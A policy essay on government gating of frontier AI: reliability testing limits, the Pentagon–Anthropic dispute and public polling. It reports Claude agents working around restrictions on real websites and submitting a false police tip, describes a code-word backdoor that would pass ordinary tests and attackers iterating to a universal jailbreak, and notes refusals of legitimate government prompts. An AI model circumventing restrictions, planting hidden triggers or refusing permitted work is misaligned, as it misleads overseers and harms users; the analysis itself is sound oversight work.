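A 50% chance of success is a poor standard for anyone who has to depend on the result, and METR also calculates a horizon for 80% success. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's figures as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Newer models manage much longer tasks, but GPT-5's figures show how sharply the horizon can fall when the required success rate rises.

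By a rough calculation, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about half a minute. Making the task about 5.5 times shorter raised its odds of success from even (50%) to 4 to 1 (80%). If every further cut of that size also multiplied the odds by four, reaching 99 to 1 would take a little over three cuts in all.

The true figure could be quite different. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Officials who set a threshold in hours would need to know how quickly difficulty rises with task length near that threshold.

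By mid-2026, the evaluators were also running short of sufficiently hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR could solve, but it still occasionally misread complicated instructions. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, because the tests alone could not settle the question.

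When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. In November, METR found that Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but it again drew much of its evidence from a questionnaire and an interview with the company. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

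Models can score near the maximum on a benchmark and still be unfit for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two lead Epoch's index of capabilities. Such tasks are hard to score automatically, so a gatekeeper who needs results within 30 days will be tempted to use tests that are easier to score.

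### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Better benchmarks would solve some of these problems, but the number of trials would still limit how low a failure rate testers can establish. Suppose a model goes through n trials without a failure, and each trial is an independent example of the work it will do after release. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out only failure rates above the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

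| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

These figures hold only if no trial fails. If one of the 30,000 trials fails, testers can only say that the failure rate is below about one in 6,300. To show a rate below one in 10,000 despite one failure, they would need about 47,000 trials.

Published tests are much smaller than this. A model that solved all 26 airline tasks in τ-bench every time could still fail on about 11% of similar tasks. Repeating each task five times helps measure consistency, but the test still covers only 26 different tasks.

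Running 30,000 trials is easy for some work, such as coding, because a computer can check overnight whether the code passes its tests. If an expert has to spend an hour judging each answer, as might happen with medical advice, 30,000 trials take 30,000 hours. To finish within a 30-day review, the government would need almost 190 experts working full time, and by Rasser's figures CAISI has a staff of about 30.

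A failure rate of one in 10,000 may also be too high for a popular model. If 100 million people each asked a model one question about their medicines, and it only just met that standard, it would fail 10,000 of them.

Rabanser and colleagues cite a much stricter target from aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration's goal of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing through testing alone that a system meets this goal would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 identical systems running continuously would need 34 years.

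Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, made this argument about flight software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered getting around the problem by running several separately written programs, so that one catches another's mistakes. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers may misunderstand the same difficult case, so the programs may fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could establish independence at such low failure rates without the impossible amount of testing that the second program was meant to avoid.

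The same problem arises when a developer uses one AI model to check another. Suppose a model gets one answer in 100 wrong and the checker misses one error in 100. If their failures are independent, only one answer in 10,000 is wrong and gets past the checker. If the checker shares the model's weaknesses and misses half its errors, that rises to one answer in 200. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against simply multiplying failure rates.

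Regulators can approve aircraft despite the limits of testing because they also examine how engineers designed the software and analysed the ways it could fail. Rabanser and colleagues note that regulators require critical flight software to behave the same way every time, which language models do not. Developers of frontier models can describe their training and precautions, but they cannot trace a model's behaviour to a written design as an aircraft engineer can.

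### When the test conditions no longer apply

Pan and colleagues say that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence that fits both. A claim such as "This model fails less than once in 10,000 uses" is incomplete without all three. A hospital would need to know whether a slightly late answer counts as a failure, and whether the tests used notes as messy as its own.

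They add that a new model, a rewritten instruction or a different set of tools may invalidate earlier test results, so someone has to retest whatever the change could affect. Frontier developers change their products often. Even the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June dispute altered how the model behaved for programmers. If 30,000 clean trials support a release and the developer updates the model a month later, officials can rely on those trials only for the parts that stayed the same.

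Attackers break the assumptions in another way, because they don't send requests at random. Suppose a safeguard fails on one harmful prompt in a million. A tester who tries 30,000 prompts at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker uses each refusal to reword the prompt and get closer to one that works. Once he finds it, he can reuse it and share it with others. Most harmful requests may soon be copies of that prompt, in which case the safeguard would fail far more often than once in a million requests.

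This is why testers look for jailbreaks by attacking safeguards instead of sampling prompts. If they spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, that is useful evidence that one is hard to find. But it does not give a failure rate, and a more skilled or patient attacker may still succeed.

### What models have done outside the test questions

Some worrying evidence about reliability in 2026 came from incidents rather than test scores. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

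In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* covered the case in October. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two months it took to detect and report the problem "unacceptable".

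Some of this happened during evaluations that sent agents onto real websites. If a benchmark records only whether an agent finished its task, the agent could even earn credit for getting round a restriction. Rabanser and colleagues' safety measure is better because it covers the steps an agent took, but it catches only breaches of rules that researchers thought to write down.

Anthropic's decision to remove live internet access prevents its agents from contacting the police during tests, but it also makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers will use the agents. Testers can build imitation websites, but an agent may behave differently on them, and GAIA shows how often imitations contain clues their makers overlooked.

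Incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate because, as Pan and colleagues point out, a count means little without the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. Ten unintended actions would suggest a serious fault in 1,000 runs but a very rare one in 100 million. Even so, a single incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible and show how long a company takes to notice it. A false tip that goes unreported for two months is a reason to worry about monitoring, whatever the rate. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a gate for frontier models alone would not have covered it.

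METR combined tests with evidence about conduct in its October review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

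METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model would remove the main reason for the conclusion, so the conclusion is short-lived. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A gatekeeper who read only the published report would probably have been too optimistic.

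### Decisions that test results can support

Tests give the strongest support to decisions to restrict a model that has shown a dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it has shown that it can, even if later attempts fail. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used poor instructions or too little computing power. Officials can therefore treat a success as strong evidence that a model belongs above the order's cyber threshold, but they should be more cautious about declaring a model safe because it failed. They would still have to ask what attackers could already do with other models.

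Tests can also support approving a model for a particular use where some failures are tolerable. A company that wants an agent to sort its email may accept one mistake in 100, and 300 trials on its own messages without a mistake would show that the agent meets that standard. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to live work. They would require more reliability when an agent acts alone than when a person checks its output. The buyer can set such a standard itself and retest the agent after an update.

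Evidence from a staged launch would be more useful than a single examination for deciding whether to release a whole model. Suppose trusted partners use a model 30,000 times without a serious failure, and the next stage will involve 300,000 similar uses. With 95% confidence, officials could expect no more than about 30 serious failures on average at that stage. They could accept that number if the failures were wrong refunds, but not if they were wrong doses of medicine. The order already provides for early access by partners, but the evidence would be useful only if partners reported how often they used the model as well as what went wrong. It would also include only the failures they could detect.

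None of this can establish that a determined attacker will fail to get past a model's safeguards, or that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million. An official who releases a model because it "passed", or holds it back until it passes, would be relying on something the tests did not measure. Rabanser and colleagues warn that good reliability scores could help justify a premature release if people treat the scores as sufficient.

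## What officials have relied on when they trusted or distrusted a model

Because tests leave so much uncertain, officials also have to rely on things like a company's past conduct or their own relations with its leaders. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these mattered, because the government explains few of its decisions about AI. The best-documented exception is the Pentagon's March 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, so government lawyers had to defend the decision in two courts.

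The label keeps a company's products out of certain government systems. The public could still use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so the label was a government purchasing decision rather than a restriction on release. But in explaining it, senior officials had to say why they distrusted a developer.

### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order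 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, it argued that Claude's task reliability was still too low, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

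At a meeting on February 24, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable", but he did not reply with test results. He said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label would imply that Claude was too risky for the Pentagon to use, while invoking the act would imply that the Pentagon needed it.

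After Anthropic refused, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on February 27 and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. The official risk assessment followed in a four-page memo dated the next Monday, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

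### Why the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic

In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role" in military decisions, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. According to press reports mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

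Michael later explained that the "approval role" came from a meeting at which Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. That arrangement would worry any military buyer, because a commander in the middle of an operation would not want to wait for a company's answer. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon before the designation that his company had no objection to the department's use of Claude in the January operation.

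All four complaints are about Anthropic's conduct rather than test results. Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations from a "potentially manageable" business matter into an "unacceptable national security threat". On his account, Anthropic's behaviour had become worse, not Claude's.

The technical part of the government's case changed in court. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then said its real concern was that Anthropic might supply an updated version with hidden changes.

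Ordinary tests are poor at catching deliberate sabotage, so a buyer has to depend partly on the developer's honesty. A developer could train a model to behave normally unless a prompt contains a secret code word. The Pentagon could then run 30,000 realistic prompts without using that word, and the model would pass.

But the same is true of every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that the only factor unique to Anthropic was "trust". Anthropic's conduct was also weak evidence that it would sabotage anything. A company planning to tamper secretly with its model would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic said openly what it would not allow and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

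Anthropic's stance better supports a different worry, that Claude might refuse a legitimate order. Anthropic does train some refusals into its models. It told Reuters that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a general could reasonably wonder what else a company with that view might train its model to refuse. Government users had already met refusals in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix.

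Unlike secret sabotage, refusals are easy to test for. The Pentagon could give each new version of Claude 1,000 realistic military requests and count the refusals. It already tests every version before using it, comparing the model's answers with baselines and human responses. Lin found no explanation in the official record for why such tests would not be enough.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Lin ruled on August 27, and the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled on September 25. The two courts largely agreed on what had happened but reached opposite results.

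| | Judge Lin, California | Appeals court majority, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
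| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Came too late and violated due process | Could come after the exclusion |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes. She ruled against the government because it had gone much further than choosing another supplier, and because she thought its reasons were a pretext. The record contained no sign of distrust until the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei publicly criticised the Pentagon's demand. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying they were "very close". Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, a post Michael did not hold.

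The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms in private. Lin thought that was unlikely because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised the company and gave it clearances.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the January operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

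The majority was not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that it cannot switch off an installed model, since the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

Katsas's reading of the law has some force, because a soldier whose software stops working is in the same danger whatever the developer's motive. But it covers nearly every developer, since all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests and change those refusals from one version to the next. If that is enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, officials can choose which companies to exclude with little guidance from the law.

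Judge Karen Henderson made a related objection in her dissent. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that the company that replaces Anthropic will know it must accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta is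 among those who have urged the court to take the case.

The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The judges are considering whether Hegseth acted lawfully. Their decision will not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and doubt about that was Anthropic's original reason for refusing.

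### What CAISI and the NSA test

The government does have a more formal way to assess models, which it divides between two bodies with different strengths:

| | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Capabilities that matter for national security, and safeguards | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Are the results public? | Some are | No, the benchmark is classified |
| How it gets models | Developers share them voluntarily | Developers share them voluntarily under Trump's June order |
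| Formal power | None over releases | Its director decides which models are "covered" |
| Staff | About 30, by Rasser's estimate | The agency keeps its staff numbers secret |

CAISI's published tests of Kimi K3 show that it has some of the expertise to judge a model on evidence, but it cannot require developers to share their models. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* cites a New York Times report that the administration had sidelined CAISI, even though the administration's own policy paper gives the center a role in assessing AI systems.

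The NSA has more influence over which models get special treatment. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it significant that the order put an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body, and notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the secret threshold. The firm adds that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

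Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, the department that is fighting Anthropic in court also decides whether Anthropic's models need early review. I know of no evidence that this overlap has affected any decision about a model, but outsiders could not find out if it had.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can also require access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. A published law sets out the Office's powers and lets it bring in independent experts. Even so, developers are also reluctant to share models with the AI Office, because it is their regulator.

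The defence act for 2026 seeks to improve the Pentagon's testing by requiring a team to assess AI models and develop testing procedures, with a framework for the whole department to follow. If the team sets a standard for how often a model may refuse a lawful order, officials in the next dispute of this kind could at least start by comparing the model's refusal rate with that standard.

### What federal buyers require

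Federal agencies also have rules about the AI they buy. In July 2025, Trump issued an order with two "unbiased AI principles", which require language models to be truthful and politically neutral. According to a Lawfare podcast, these principles apply only to models the government buys, so a developer can still sell a model that breaks them to everyone else.

The principle on truth is close to a requirement for task reliability. It requires models to put historical accuracy and objectivity first and to admit uncertainty, but it sets no maximum error rate. A developer could claim that a model meets the principle whether it gets 2% or 12% of factual questions wrong, and an official could reject the model in either case by saying that it had failed.

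Neutrality is even harder to measure. Suppose an official asks a model whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Economists disagree, so one reader may see a careful answer as balanced while another sees it as partisan. A neutrality rule is meant to keep politics out of a model's answers, but it lets a political appointee decide which answers count as political.

Enforcement has been weak so far. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model are "pretty harsh". An article in Lawfare criticizes the administration for not imposing any, and for not reassessing models when people present evidence of violations.

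In April 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to test AI before using it for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions that affect people's rights or safety. Cloud services also need security approval through FedRAMP, which does not measure whether a model's answers are right. Claude received FedRAMP approval at the highest level in June 2025, eight months before Hegseth called its maker a security risk.

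In January 2026, Hegseth added a rule that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". The negotiations with Anthropic broke down over this rule. A model could pass every test of accuracy, neutrality and security and still fail the rule if its developer prohibited some lawful uses.

### Saif Khan on "vibes"

Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, thinks the government's approach to releases is no more rigorous. He told Politico in June that it was "almost vibes-based" because officials had dismissed the risks of AI and so had not hired the experts they would need to judge a model, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

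Khan is not a neutral observer, since he also joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. He exaggerated in describing "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", since Fable 5 was back within days. But people in the industry had similar complaints. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a formal process to replace ad hoc decisions. An adviser to several developers said the developers were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

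PYMNTS reports no official reply to Khan. Lutnick came closest to replying when he lifted the June controls and cited his department's unpublished evaluation. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the government had justified those controls with verbal evidence and that nobody had reported an expert-led evaluation. The August framework may be more systematic, but it is also secret.

Khan is clearly right that the system is opaque. It is harder to say whether it runs on vibes, because outsiders can't distinguish a careful classified evaluation from a hunch. The government can measure a model's abilities, but outsiders can't see whether those measurements change the government's decisions.

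### Capability, conduct and politics

Officials did not base their trust on political friendship alone. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, yet in June the administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials also wanted Anthropic's technology when it was useful enough. Lin cites news reports that the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos in April, a month after the Pentagon had declared the company a threat. By May, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation, according to Axios.

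Trump's view also changed quickly. After meeting Anthropic's leaders at the G7 summit in June, he said the company was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI. His Commerce Department was still keeping Fable 5 off the market at the time, and in July government lawyers filed another brief defending the designation.

One explanation for these events is that a model's capability determines how much officials care about it, while their relations with the developer affect how harshly they treat it. Officials made a request of OpenAI but imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic with almost no warning. That difference could also have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and agreed to wait, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale to the public. Two companies and a handful of decisions are too few to tell which explanation is right, and officials may have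 had intelligence that they could not share.

Officials have good reason to consider a developer's conduct. Federal contracting officers already have to check that a supplier has a satisfactory record of integrity. Suppose two developers offer models with identical test scores, but one reported its last serious failure within two days and the other hid it for two months. An official would be right to trust the first developer more, because it is more likely to report the next failure.

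A developer's opinion of the president is no evidence of whether its model can be trusted. Michael's memo cited both relevant and irrelevant conduct. A supplier that questions one military operation may hesitate over the next, so the Pentagon had reason to ask about that. But a company's newspaper interviews are very weak evidence of whether it will tamper with its software.

The Pentagon's main argument against Claude is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another developer, but not a reason to keep a model from the public. In March, the Pentagon treated Anthropic's ability to change Claude as a danger. In June, the Commerce Department wanted Anthropic to use that same ability to repair Fable 5's safeguards. Both views can be reasonable, since a general needs a model that nobody will alter without his knowledge, while the public is safer if a developer can fix a dangerous flaw within hours.

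## Whether the public would trust a government gate

Most Americans have little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and most also want it to regulate AI more. These opinions are compatible, since people can want regulation and still doubt that the government will do it well. But they don't show whether a government gate would make people trust AI more or just give them another institution to distrust.

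### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,330 people. Of these, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Even among the few who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% said "too little". When asked who should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure.

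Demand for rules was still high in September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of adults said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The slowdown mentioned in that question was not much of a drawback to these respondents, because 77% of them already wanted companies to slow down or stop.

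Confidence in the government is much lower. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew and Annenberg surveyed people within weeks of each other. If both results are right, at least 32% of Americans thought the government should regulate AI more but doubted that it could do so well, because the 65% who wanted more regulation and the 67% who doubted the government add up to 132%.

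Pew's figures by party suggest that much of this doubt depends on who is president. Each column includes independents who lean towards the party.

| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, under Biden | 70% | 54% |
| February 2026, under Trump | 61% | 74% |

A gate run by the president's appointees would probably have the same problem. Democrats might distrust its decisions now, and Republicans might distrust them once a Democrat is president, even if the tests stayed the same. Pew finished its survey on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum and more than three months before Trump's order, so its respondents were not reacting to the current gate.

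More recent polls also show little confidence in politicians on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 31% of 2,140 adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. Ipsos likewise found that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly.

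Some of the doubt is about competence. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Fox News poll from January in which voters were more likely than in 2023 to think the federal government could not regulate AI properly. More testers and a bigger budget might reassure those voters, whereas a different president would not necessarily do so.

The exact figures depend on how the question is worded. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of adults had a lot of or some trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or none. Distrust was 20 points higher in the February survey, which asked about confidence in "the U.S. government". Confidence is low across the polls, but a claim that exactly two-thirds of Americans distrust the government on AI is too precise.

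### What the June polls asked

Two polls from June 2026 asked more directly about a gate. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research group that favours safety rules for AI, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Verasight, a survey research company, sponsored its own poll of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, while Fable 5 was off the market.

According to AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 59% of voters supported letting government experts test the most advanced models before release, and 23% opposed it. Asked to choose between required and voluntary review, 65% preferred required and 22% voluntary. Trump had signed an order for voluntary review eight days before the poll began. But in another question the pollsters told voters that White House officials "are considering" an order on formal safety review, so support for that idea does not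 measure support for the order he had signed.

The question on required review also left out the most important part of a gate: whether officials could refuse a model, how long they could take and whether a company could appeal. The wording mentioned only that companies would have to submit their models to the government before release. A voter who wanted the government to test every model and publish the results, without the power to stop any of them, could also have chosen "required review".

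A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release had 71% support among voters, 12 points more than testing by government experts. Both questions included the objection that government might gain too much influence or control. The gap may therefore reflect distrust of government testers, but the question about company testing also described the tests as a way to ensure that "bad actors" could not weaponise the models, which probably raised support.

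Support for a gate in principle was even higher in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), where 81% favoured giving the federal government authority to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". But every model poses some risk, and the question left open who would make that finding. It also had no neutral option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side or skip it.

Fewer people chose the government when Verasight let them say they were unsure. In safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, 15% preferred the companies, and 35% were unsure. The government's share was lower still when the question concerned the real dispute over Anthropic's model. 30% trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not know enough about the situation to have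 an opinion.

The headline finding of Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) is that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety. That is accurate for the people who chose between the two, but 70% of adults did not pick the government. Few respondents had lost anything in the shutdown, since only 9% of those who had heard of any AI tool had used Claude in the previous month. Support for a power to block models might be lower among people who had just lost one they used at work.

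Verasight also ran a small experiment on how naming a policy's sponsor affects support. It asked everyone in its sample about a senator's proposal to transfer 50% of AI companies' stock to a public fund, but told only half of them that the senator was Bernie Sanders. His name lowered support from 69% to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. A gate that people associate with Trump may similarly lose support among Democrats.

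### Independent experts, whoever they are

The AIPI and Verasight questions mostly asked people to compare the government with AI companies. That comparison favors the government because many Americans distrust the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Support for the government is lower when people can choose someone other than the government or the companies.

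In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Independent experts also came first in *AI Governance* by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI.

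The table shows how the government's rating changes with the question and the alternatives.

| Poll | Question | Government | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Who should set safety standards and evaluate compliance? | 62% | Companies 24% |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | Companies 15% |
| Verasight | Who is better trusted to judge whether Anthropic's model is safe? | 30% | Anthropic 14% |
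| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Federal agencies 51% | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61% |
| Navigator Research | Which three do you trust most to regulate AI? | New federal agency 33% | Independent experts 48%, AI companies 21% |

Fathom's respondents trusted tech companies more than federal agencies, while AIPI's respondents preferred government standards to company ones by more than two to one. Both results could be right, because people may trust companies more than agencies and still want the government to set the standards.

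Calling a government agency "bipartisan" may also make it more attractive. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a "bipartisan" government agency to regulate AI. Pew's results by party suggest why the word might appeal. But a president who can dismiss the agency's members can dominate it even if they come from both parties, so they would need legal protection from dismissal for the label to be meaningful.

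"Independent experts" are popular partly because they are unnamed, so respondents can imagine whichever experts they like. For a real gate, the government would have to appoint particular people, and critics would look up their donors, former employers and political views, as METR's critics have done. The experts would probably become less popular once they held back a model that millions of people wanted, or released one that did harm.

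Trusting experts to test a model is also different from trusting them to decide what happens to it. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, while 54% wanted the US government to create the rules for companies that develop AI and 53% wanted companies to create shared rules (people could support both). These results fit an arrangement in which independent experts measure the risk and elected officials decide how much of it to allow, which resembles the legal gates that Conner and Rasser want.

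### Making people choose

In an ordinary poll, people can support safety, innovation, independence and national leadership all at once, but a conjoint experiment makes them choose between bundles of features. For example, researchers might show someone pairs of holidays that differ in price, length and destination, then use many such choices to work out which feature matters most.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this with AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Participants saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal had three features, with two versions of each:

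- It aimed mainly at innovation or mainly at safety.
- It put either the government or technology firms in charge.
- It worked at either the national or the international level.

The features combine to make eight possible proposals. Participants saw the proposals in pairs, chose the one they preferred, and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how often people chose a proposal with a given feature, averaging over the other features. A result of 50% means the feature made no difference.

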